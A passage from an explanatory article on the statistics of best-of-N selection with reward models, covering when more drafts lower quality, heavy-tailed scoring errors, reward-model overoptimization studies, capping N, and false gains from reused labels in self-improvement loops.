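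V(N) also depends only on the order of the scores. Because the identity uses the same Q for every N, one set of labelled drafts gives an estimate of V(N) for every N up to the size of the set. With K drafts ranked from lowest to highest score, the draft at rank j gets the weight C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For best-of-four selection from the example's eight drafts, the top five drafts get weights of 50%, 29%, 14%, 6% and 1%, from highest rank to lowest. If drafts have tied scores, the team can average their labels before applying the weights.

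A model that detects only unfinished drafts, like the one in the top-versus-bottom comparison, has a very different Q from the running example's. If one draft in eight is unfinished, Q jumps at the 12.5th percentile and is flat above it. Adding a second draft then gives seven-eighths of the improvement that selection can produce, and adding a hundredth gives almost none.

### When more drafts make the result worse

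An extra draft changes the result only if it beats the current leader. For a particular quantile u to lie between the two, all N earlier drafts have to be below u and the new one above it, which has probability u^N(1−u). Gui and colleagues use this to write the value of one more draft as

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1−u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in average quality at u. The weights u^N(1−u) are never negative. If Q never falls, no extra draft can lower the expected quality. V can fall only if Q turns down somewhere.

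The weights are largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of adding one more draft depends mainly on the slope of Q around the top 1/N of scores. A fall in quality at the 99th percentile matters most when N is near 99 and matters little when N is 4.

Suppose the model in the running example has a fault that affects only the top 1% of scores. The drafts with those scores are 0.5 standard deviations worse than average, perhaps because they imitate a style the model scores too highly. The straight line implies they would be 0.80 standard deviations better than average.

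| Drafts (N) | Winners from the top 1% | V(N) without the fault | V(N) with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 32 | 27% | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 512 | 99% | 0.91 | −0.49 |

With the fault, quality peaks at about 12 drafts. At 64 drafts, almost all of the gain is gone, and at 512 the team would do far better to pick a draft at random. Neither of the earlier tests would reveal this, because the fault changes each result by only about one standard error, even with all the labels in the example. Pairwise accuracy drops from 59.7% to about 59.0%, and the gap between the top and bottom of eight drafts drops from 0.85 to 0.75.

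Even without a fault, gains slow down quickly. Doubling the improvement from 0.43 to 0.85 takes about 275 drafts per prompt.

Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for V(N): steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. They state a theorem that V changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of true quality. This is true when Q changes direction at most once, but not in general. Suppose quality is 0 below the 30th percentile of scores, 1 from the 30th to the 90th, 0 from the 90th to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. Then V is 0.60 for one draft, 0.72 for two, 0.05 for fifty, and 0.63 for a thousand. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that V changes direction no more often than Q. They also warn that an average over prompts can change direction several times even if each prompt's curve does so only once, for example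 if quality peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones. A team that stops at the first N where improvement ends may therefore miss a higher V at a larger N.

### How the size of rare errors decides the outcome

Whether Q falls at the top of the ranking depends largely on how common very large scoring errors are. Gui and colleagues analyze the case in which the score is true quality plus an independent error, and quality has a fixed maximum. An extremely high score can then come from a very good draft or a very large error, and if large errors are rare enough, a very good draft is the more likely explanation.

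They measure this with the slope of the error's log density. If p(t) is the density of an error of size t, let

ψ(t) = −d/dt log p(t).

If we credit a draft with one more unit of quality, we need one unit less of error to explain its score. On a log scale, ψ measures how much more likely this makes the explanation. The important property is how ψ behaves as t grows.

For normal errors, ψ(t) = t/σ², which grows without limit. The highest scores then go almost only to the best outputs, and Q rises towards the maximum. More drafts keep helping, but each further improvement takes many more drafts.

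For Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially on both sides, ψ settles at 1/b, where b is the scale of the error, and Q levels off. Suppose half the answers are right, a right answer adds 1 to the score, and b = 1. At very high scores, the log odds that an answer is right are then 1, a probability of 73%, so drawing more drafts can't raise the share of selected answers that are right above 73%.

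Some errors are heavy-tailed, such as those with a Student's t distribution, a bell curve on which extreme values are much more common than under the normal. For these errors, ψ falls back to zero. A huge score is almost no evidence of quality, because a huge error is nearly as plausible with a bad draft as with a good one. Q and V both return to the prompt's average. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. When answers are either right or wrong and half of them are right, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number of drafts is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five.

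A higher correlation between score and quality delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved only from 12 drafts at a correlation of 0.5 to 32 at 0.95. Gui and colleagues ran 162 combinations of error type, correlation and distribution of quality, with up to 512 drafts. When quality was uniformly distributed, normal errors never produced a decline, and t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom always did. With 30 degrees of freedom, V was still rising at 512 drafts, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. These simulations satisfy the theory's assumptions, so they mostly confirm the calculations and don't show which kind of error real ranking models make.

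Even normally distributed errors can do harm when they depend on output quality. If the scores of bad outputs vary more than those of good ones, the highest scores mostly belong to bad outputs. In four of six such simulations, V rose and then fell as the number of drafts increased to 512. In the worst, it ended below the quality of a random pick. In another of the four, quality fell after 32 drafts even though the model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly. A ranking model for code would fit this description if it scored working programs consistently but broken ones erratically.

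Evidence on real reward models is limited. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. They proved that under heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the starting model. When they searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, the tails looked light, but they warn that later reward sources may have heavier tails, since these are common in many real applications.

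A team can check its own model by plotting the share of wrong answers that score above each value, with the share on a log scale. If the error is independent of quality, the curve bends down ever more steeply for normal errors, becomes a straight line for Laplace errors, and flattens out for heavy-tailed ones. Telling these shapes apart depends on the last few points, which are also the noisiest because only about three of the example's 3,200 drafts lie in the top 0.1%.

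### Measured rises and falls

The best-known measurements of the decline are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses with the proxies and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

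The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·d), with d² = log N − (N−1)/N.

Here d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the outputs from what the language model normally produces. The value of d grows slowly, from 1.1 with 8 drafts to 1.8 with 64 and 3.2 with 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it with 60,000 and found that it fit the new data too.

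They attribute the two terms to different causes. They connect α with ordinary noise in the proxy, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. If the errors are normally distributed, this noise can never make the gold score fall, which is the ρ·z rule again. They attribute the decline, and so β, mostly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the patterns the proxy learned are no longer reliable. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

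Larger proxies and more training data raised gold scores and reduced their decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely improved on chance. A larger language model gained less from selection but peaked at almost the same d. The main doubt is whether the results carry over to people, because the proxies and the gold model belonged to the same family and the gold labels had no noise. The experiment also couldn't measure the error from any difference between the gold model and what people want.

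Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how far the peak moves with more training data. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons give information about at most 2M. Even perfect use of this information can't do better than finding the best of them. If quality is normal with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

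σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. Selecting from more drafts doesn't raise the limit if the ranking model has too little data, and more data doesn't help if N is too small. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. If p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only about 24%.

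Measurements by Aouad and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain when labels had no noise, and about 95% or 96% when a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain. They chose the best N on the same prompts they used to measure the gain, which biases each peak slightly upward, another example of the winner's curse.

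### Auditing the top and capping N

With labels for its own drafts, a team can look for a downturn directly. Gui and colleagues use the tail excess, the average true quality of the drafts above some score quantile minus the average quality of all drafts for the same prompt. A negative value means that the drafts the model likes best are worse than a random pick. They tested an audit based on it with the correctness half of PPE, which has 32 responses to each prompt:

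1. Split the prompts into two halves, with the same mix of generating models in each.
2. On the first half, compute the tail excess of the four highest-scoring responses out of 32.
3. If the excess is positive, keep N at 32. If it is negative, find which N from 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 gives the most correct answers on this half, and make that the cap.
4. On the second half, compare selection under the cap with best-of-32.
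5. Swap the halves and repeat.

The split guards against the winner's curse, because the N that looks best on one half owes part of its lead to chance.

Gui and colleagues applied the audit to 13 trained reward models on five tasks, for a total of 65 combinations. Tail excess was negative in six, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two drafts and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, any selection lowered correctness, and best-of-32 was 17, 17 and 8 points worse than a random pick. The improvement from the cap remained significant after correction for multiple tests for these four models, but not for the other two. Compared with best-of-32, the cap raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points across the six combinations, but by 0.9 points across all 65, because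 most needed no cap.

Wrong programs near the top of the ranking were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to define the requested function and document it. This is consistent with reward models favoring code that looks good, although the comparison doesn't establish what caused the high scores.

Gui and colleagues compared how well tail excess, which looks at the top of the ranking, and ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted where a cap would help. With two halves for each of the 65 combinations, they had 130 cases, and the cap clearly helped in nine. Tail excess separated these nine from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for pairwise accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.003 to 0.042, includes zero, and nine cases are too few to show which of two such good predictors is better.

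Low pairwise accuracy explains the close result. In four of the six failing combinations, the reward model ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and in the other two it ordered 51.4% and 53.7% correctly. Testing pairwise accuracy on these tasks would have given reason to doubt the model before looking at its top scores. These data contained no examples of the theoretically dangerous case, in which a model has good accuracy but a bad top 1%. However, a fault in the top 1% would be hard to detect with 32 responses per prompt, and the reward models date from 2024 or earlier.

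In a controlled experiment, Gui and colleagues had the reward model Tulu-3 8B score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model received both question and answer, the correctness of the top-ranked answer didn't decline significantly as the number of answers grew. When it received only the answer, in the place where the user's message normally goes, correctness peaked with four answers and was 6.0 points lower with 256. The missing question was apparently not the main cause, because replacing it with a placeholder in the normal format didn't produce a significant decline. The wrong input format probably contributed, and that mistake is easy to make and to fix.

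Audit results for a reward model on one generating model's outputs don't transfer to another's. On MBPP+, Eurus-RM-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points for programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points for programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

An audit also cannot support a larger N than the number of drafts it used. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured on a finite pool, there is another that looks nearly the same up to the pool's size and later falls back to the average. If two versions of Q differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their values of V(N) differ by at most N·δ times the full range of quality. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores can change the result of best-of-8 selection by less than 1% of that range, but it can change the result of best-of-1,000 selection by 63%.

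The 400 prompts with 8 drafts each can therefore support choosing a cap on N from 1 to 8, but no higher. Even within that range, choosing a cap is harder than finding a positive tail excess. When all eight drafts are rated on half the prompts, the top draft's expected excess is 0.43, which is more than five standard errors. The expected advantage of best-of-eight over best-of-four is only 0.12, or 2.3 standard errors.

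If the team is considering N = 64, it should draw 64 drafts for each prompt, but it doesn't need to label them all. Raters can judge one random draft and the top-ranked draft among the first 8, the first 16, the first 32 and all 64. That takes at most five ratings per prompt, and fewer when the same draft keeps winning. These ratings measure V(N) at the values the team might use, which is more useful for the decision than a full ranking of eight drafts.

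### Selecting less greedily

A cap lowers N for every prompt. Other methods keep all the drafts but rely less on the highest score. In soft best-of-N, the chance of picking a draft rises with its score, and a setting λ determines how steeply. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very high λ it is ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best λ or N from a sample with both model scores and true quality. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they reversed the relation between score and quality in the top 5%. With about 50 or more drafts, tuned soft best-of-N gave around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

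On PPE, the choice between a cap and soft selection made little difference. Gui and colleagues set λ on one half of the prompts and tested it on the other. In the six failing combinations, soft selection and the cap each added 9.2 points over best-of-32.

A pessimistic rule lowers the scores of responses that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they treat a large prediction error as a sign that the score is unreliable and subtract a multiple of the error from the score. Training the network needs prompts and generated responses but no quality labels.

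On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward model alone reached 79.3% correct at its best N and fell to 71.5% at 512 drafts. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks unlike those used to train the network, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty.

Yu and colleagues also ignored the reward model's score and picked the response with the smallest prediction error. This did better than the combination on BigBench-Hard (22.1% at 512 drafts) and on a set of competition mathematics problems (11.9% against 10.1%). On GSM8K it was less than a point worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical responses, and adding the reward model's score made the choice worse on two of the three sets. The experiment shows that a penalty can limit the damage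 from a weak ranking model. It gives much less reason to expect the penalty to help when the model ranks well, since a good response may also be unusual.

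## Why many rounds with one ranking are not many pieces of evidence

Best-of-N selection uses a ranking once, but many systems reuse the same scores or labels, for example in a filter with several passes or a loop that tests a new version every day on the same 400 prompts. Each round adds figures to the log, and a long log looks like a lot of evidence. This can mislead a team into counting old labels as new ones, expecting the gains from repeated cuts with the same scores to accumulate, or choosing later candidates by how earlier ones did on the same items.

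### Old labels counted as new

A model that orders 204 of 400 labelled pairs correctly is 0.4 standard errors above chance, with a p-value of about 0.7. Suppose a loop checks the model against the same 400 labels in each of 50 rounds. The log then holds 20,000 comparisons, 10,200 of them correct. If the team treats these as independent, the standard error is 0.35 points, z is 2.8 and p is about 0.005, even though the accuracy is still 51.0% and no rater has judged a new pair.

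The false z equals 0.4·√R after R rounds, so it reaches 2.0 at round 25 and passes any threshold if the loop runs long enough. The same inflation can make a model with no information look significantly better than chance. With 50 replays, this takes only 203 correct pairs out of 400, which happens about 40% of the time. About as often, the model gets 197 or fewer and looks significantly worse than chance.

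The correct calculation takes account of how similar the rounds are. Let each round's accuracy have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the results of any two rounds. The variance of their sum contains R variances and R(R − 1) covariances of rσ² each. Dividing by R² gives the variance of the average:

Var(mean) = (σ²/R) · (1 + (R − 1)r).

As R grows, this variance falls towards rσ² but never below it. The effective number of rounds is R / (1 + (R − 1)r), which cannot exceed 1/r. Multiplying the effective number of rounds by 400 gives the effective sample size in pairs, if the pairs within a round are independent.

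| Correlation between rounds | Effective rounds out of 5 | Effective rounds out of 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | none |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Replaying the same labels for the same model makes the correlation between rounds r = 1, so 50 rounds give no more evidence than one. Drawing a different random subset each round helps, but the size of the pool still limits the evidence. If each round uses 400 pairs from a pool of 1,000, two rounds share 160 pairs on average, so r = 0.4. Any number of these rounds then gives at most as much evidence as 2.5 independent rounds, or 1,000 pairs.

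Results for different candidates are also correlated if the candidates are tested on the same items against the same current version. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 44% to 60% of the error variance in a candidate's measured gain was specific to that candidate and the rest was shared, so the errors of two candidates had a correlation of about 0.40 to 0.56. Averaging the measured gains of four such candidates reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.5 to 1.8 independent results would.

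This problem cannot be detected from the spread between rounds, because correlated rounds give similar results, which makes their average look precise. With r = 0.5 and 50 rounds, a standard error computed from that spread is about seven times too small. With r = 1, the spread is zero. The team should instead resample the distinct labelled prompts and recompute the results of every round in each resample.

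Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example with ten measurements on each of two rats from a population with a mean of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval for the mean of 32.9 to 40.2 and a p-value against the true mean of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Using one average per rat gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4 and a p-value of 0.287. Measurements on the same rat had a correlation of 0.83, so by the formula above the 20 measurements carry about as much information as 2.4 independent ones. Learning more about the population would require more rats, because further measurements on these two would only describe them better.

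Even a much weaker correlation can inflate the false-positive rate. With ten observations in each of two groups and a within-group correlation of 0.30, Lazic puts the rate at 37% instead of 5%. He found clear pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* describes the same problem in cell biology, when researchers count thousands of cells from a few tissue samples as independent.

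The clearest sign of repeated counting in a selection log is a sample size larger than the number of distinct labels. Another is a p-value that keeps shrinking while the accuracy stays at 51%. Counting each label once fixes the problem, and the result to report is then 204 correct out of 400.

### Repeated cuts on a frozen ranking

A frozen ranking gives each draft the same score, with the same error, in every round. Suppose a team keeps the top half of a large pool of drafts for one prompt, then the top half of those, and so on for five rounds. It ends up with the same drafts as if it had kept the top 1/32 at the start. The later rounds make the cut stricter but add no new information about quality.

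The expected gain is again the correlation times the average score. For the top 1/32, that is 0.3 × 2.25, or 0.68 standard deviations of quality. The first round gains 0.24, so a team that expected the same gain from each of the five rounds would forecast 1.20.

| Rounds | Share kept | Average score | Average quality | Correlation among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
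| 1 | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.27 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1.65 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1.97 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 2.25 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

New scores with independent errors would do much better than the frozen ranking. At a correlation of 0.3, the error variance in one score is about 10.1 times the variance of quality. Averaging five scorings cuts that to 2.0 times and raises the correlation to 0.58. Keeping the top 1/32 by the average score then gains about 1.30, nearly twice as much as the frozen ranking. If the errors of the five scorings have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging reduces the error variance less, by the formula for the variance of a mean, and the gain is only 0.85.

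Instead of scoring the whole pool five times, the team could score only the survivors afresh before each cut and rank them by the new scores alone. This takes fewer than two scorings per draft on average and still gains about 1.1. With either method, each scoring must have new errors, which usually requires new human raters rather than another run of the same model.

The first cut reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 0.60, but quality varies as much as before around its expected value at each score. The score therefore explains less of the remaining variation in quality, and the correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.19. The model has not become worse, since a draft that scores one unit higher is still 0.3 units better on average. Among survivors of the first cut, the model orders about 56% of random pairs correctly, compared with 59.7% in the full pool. After five cuts, it orders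 about 53% correctly. Even with perfect labels, the team would need about 2,500 pairs for a 90% chance of distinguishing that accuracy from a coin flip.

Researchers who study student admissions call this loss range restriction. In *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) simulated 1,000 applicants whose entrance-test scores had a correlation of 0.57 with later success. They admitted the top 20% by the sum of test score and an unrelated school grade. Among those admitted, the test's correlation with success was 0.37. Applicants with low test scores needed high grades to get in, which made the two predictors negatively correlated among those admitted and caused part of the drop. Removing that effect raised the correlation only to 0.40, so the narrower range caused most of the loss. Zimmermann and colleagues quote the psychologist Cyril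 Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it orders the people it has admitted.

If selection used only the score, a formula by Thorndike recovers the original correlation from the one among survivors:

ρ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²),

where r is the correlation among survivors and u is the standard deviation of the scores before selection divided by the one after. After the first cut, r is 0.186 and u is 1.66, which gives 0.30 again. (The article prints the formula without the square on u under the root, but the square is necessary.) The correction assumes that quality rises in a straight line with the score and varies equally around that line everywhere. It is also too low when something else influenced the selection. In the simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues, where grades counted too, the estimate fell short by 0.07 on average when 30% of applicants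 got in and by 0.14 when 10% did. A filter that also rejects long drafts could have the same effect.

A medical school never finds out how its rejected applicants would have done, but a team with drafts can have a random sample of the rejected ones rated, and then it needs no correction for the missing ratings. The team should also check whether any selection happened before the first recorded round. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* notes that applicants have already selected themselves from a wider population before a school tests them. Drafts have been preselected in a similar way if the policy that wrote them was trained on outputs that the same ranking model picked.

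Repeated cuts also magnify any fault at the top of the ranking, because the highest-scoring drafts become a larger share of the survivors. In the earlier example, drafts in the top 1% of scores are 0.5 standard deviations worse than average. After five halvings, the survivors are 0.26 standard deviations better than the original pool, compared with 0.68 without the fault. After six they are 0.08 worse, and after seven they are 0.50 worse because they all come from the top 1%. Their average score still rises over these rounds, from 2.25 after five to 2.51 after six and 2.75 after seven, so a team that watches only the scores would see steady progress.

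To check whether several rounds amounted to one selection, the team can apply the final cut to the scores from the first round. If the same drafts survive, the rounds were one selection. If the gap between the survivors' average score and their fresh ratings widens each round, that also suggests the rounds were one selection.

### Candidates chosen in the light of earlier results

Testing many candidates produces false acceptances even when the data are fresh each time. With 20 useless candidates, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, as with the 20 useless ranking models in the pairwise test. A multiple-testing correction can account for this if the team listed the candidates before seeing any results.

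In adaptive data analysis, the results of earlier analyses of a dataset determine which analysis of the same data comes next. A loop is adaptive in this sense if the prompts that the current version failed on are used to write the next version. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why ordinary statistical guarantees then fail. A test with a 5% error rate has that rate for any candidate chosen without reference to the test data. Once earlier results on those data have shaped the candidate, the data are no longer an independent sample for testing it. Tuning training settings, choosing features and deciding when to stop training can all create this dependence if they use the held-out set.

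Freedman's paradox is a classic case. A researcher has many variables, none of them related to the outcome, and keeps those that happen to show a significant relationship. The researcher then runs a regression on the same data with only those variables and finds significant relationships. This second analysis looks like a small, planned study because it omits the discarded variables.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates this dependence from the other two sources of false acceptances in self-improvement loops: picking the best of several candidates within a round and testing over many rounds. Those two arise even with fresh data. In the paper's experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes that the compared methods accepted were not real improvements.

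They also show how to count the candidates that a loop might have tested. Suppose it proposes 4 candidates per round and has accepted 5 by the start of round 20. The 5 acceptances could have fallen in 11,628 different sets of rounds, with 4 possible winners each time. That makes almost 12 million possible histories, each of which could have led to different candidates in round 20. By the end of that round, the loop has made at most 80 comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for 80 would require a lead of about 3.2 standard errors. Allowing for every possible history in round 20 would require about 6.0. This count assumes that the candidate generator learns only which candidates won. If it also received exact scores or lists of failed prompts, many more histories would be possible.

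A test can also need many more labels when candidates are chosen adaptively than when they are fixed in advance. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that the number of labels needed to estimate m fixed quantities to a given accuracy grows with log m, so going from 20 to 400 candidates roughly doubles it. If each choice can depend on earlier results and the team reports plain averages, the number can grow in proportion to m in the worst case, so the same change would require twenty times as many labels. Even one adaptive step can cause serious error.

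Their simplest example has n samples of d attributes, all noise. An analyst combines the attributes, flipping the sign of each one whose measured average is negative. The true average of the combination is 0, but its measured average is √(2/π)·√(d/n). With 400 samples and 100 attributes, that is 0.40, or eight standard errors.

A short Python program shows the same effect with 400 labelled pairs. In each round, it creates a ranking that orders each pair at random and tests it against the labels. If the ranking is right less than half the time, the program reverses it. The program then decides each pair by majority vote among all the rankings so far.

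```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
n, rounds = 400, 101                  # use an odd number of rounds
labels = rng.choice([-1, 1], n)       # the fixed label set
new_labels = rng.choice([-1, 1], n)   # labels for 400 new pairs
votes = np.zeros(n)
new_votes = np.zeros(n)

for _ in range(rounds):
    ranking = rng.choice([-1, 1], n)      # random order on old pairs
    new_ranking = rng.choice([-1, 1], n)  # the same rule on new pairs
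    sign = 1 if np.mean(ranking == labels) >= 0.5 else -1
    votes += sign * ranking
    new_votes += sign * new_ranking

print(np.mean(np.sign(votes) == labels))
print(np.mean(np.sign(new_votes) == new_labels))
```

The table gives the expected results. The second column shows the result for the best single ranking from a fixed list of the same length. A loop would end with the same expected result if it kept the highest scorer but didn't use earlier results to make its proposals.

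| Rounds | Best of a fixed list, old labels | Panel, old labels | Panel, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 54.0% | 55.4% | 50% |
| 101 | 56.3% | 65.6% | 50% |
| 401 | 57.4% | 78.8% | 50% |
| 1,001 | 58.1% | 89.7% | 50% |

After the reversals, each ranking agrees with the old labels 52.0% of the time on average. That is less than one standard error above chance, so almost none of these rankings would stand out alone. But they all agree slightly more than chance with the same 400 labels, and the vote combines these small coincidences into a higher accuracy that does not carry over to new pairs. A Bonferroni correction for all 102 tests (101 rankings and one panel) does not rule out the panel's result, because it requires an accuracy of about 58.7%, which the panel easily exceeds.

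Real loops usually fall between the two columns for old labels. Few combine every past result as efficiently as this program, but a language model that reads its failures on the test items can get far more information per round than one yes-or-no answer. Hu and Tang point out that reuse may also block real improvements as well as false ones, because a version that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score on the reused items, and later candidates have to beat that score.

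The usual sign of adaptive overfitting is a score that rises on the selection set but not on items outside the loop. In Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, entrants receive scores on one test set many times, and the organisers then rank the final entries on an unused one. Dwork and colleagues note that comparing the two sets of scores often reveals considerable overfitting. Another sign is a candidate that contains details from particular test items, such as an instruction about a product that only three of the prompts mention.

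A team can also replace the labels with coin flips and rerun the whole loop, keeping everything else the same, including the number of rounds and the feedback to whatever writes the candidates. No candidate can truly do better on random labels, so any gain is overfitting. If the loop gains six points with the real labels and five with the random ones, the six points are weak evidence of improvement.

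## What experiments with repeated selection have found

The number of items a real loop uses to choose between candidates is the main influence on how far its scores drift from the truth. Hu and Tang made the fullest measurements. They let language models rewrite their own instructions and used 600 held-out items to measure how good each version really was.

### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

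In the main runs, the same model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, solves the tasks and proposes changes to the instruction. The starting instruction is one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model reads the current instruction and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The loop scores all four on the selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current version (the incumbent). The selection set contains the same 16, 64 or 256 items in every generation. The three tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A program can check the answers on all three.

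The first rewrite often helped, but most later ones did harm. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting. The average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. A 14-billion-parameter model was not much better at proposing changes. With so few real improvements available, such a loop has many chances to accept a bad change that scored well by chance.

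### Shared and separate errors

Hu and Tang write the measured gain of candidate k over the incumbent as

measured gain = Δₖ + c + ηₖ.

Here Δₖ is the true gain, c is the error that all the candidates in a generation share, and ηₖ is the candidate's own error. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains within a generation and e the standard deviation of the candidates' own errors. If everything is normally distributed, the best-looking of K candidates overstates its true gain on average by

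κ · e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates. The shared error does not appear because it averages zero on fresh items.

Suppose the measured gain has a variance of 0.1 per item, half of it specific to each candidate. Then e is 5.6 points with 16 items and 1.4 with 256. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 7 points, about what Hu and Tang found on TREC, the winner's measured gain is too high by 3.6 points with 16 items and 0.3 with 256. If the true gains vary less, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, these errors rise to 5.3 and 0.7 points, because the choice of winner depends more on chance.

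The loop also discards candidates that appear to lose, which raises the bias further. A candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error looks better 16% of the time, and in those cases its error averages 1.53 standard errors. With 16 items, one standard error is 7.9 points in this example, so when the loop accepts a candidate that is truly 7.9 points worse, it would log a gain of about 4 points on average.

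To test the model on real loops, Hu and Tang took the distribution of true gains from separate pilot runs and predicted how much the measured gains of changes accepted in the first generation would overstate the true gains. The predictions were 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points with 16, 64 and 256 items, and the observed averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. The predictions were less accurate for individual settings. With 16 items, the overstatement on Banking77 was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, and for the smaller model on TREC it was 1.9 against 5.9. These two observed figures come from only four and six accepted changes, so the model is better supported as a description of the average than of any one task.

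### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang's exploratory runs had only three seeds per configuration. They also took the proposer's failure examples from the selection set, so a larger set gave the proposer more information and also made the score more accurate. For the main study, they wrote down their hypotheses before the first run, used eight seeds, drew a new held-out sample and took the failure examples from a separate pool. The table gives the final results in percentage points for loops that keep any version with a higher score.

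| Setting | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 64 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B model | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

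Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in this inflation was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not on Banking77 (p = 0.058). With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction rose from an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 items, it rose from 0.0 to 1.7.

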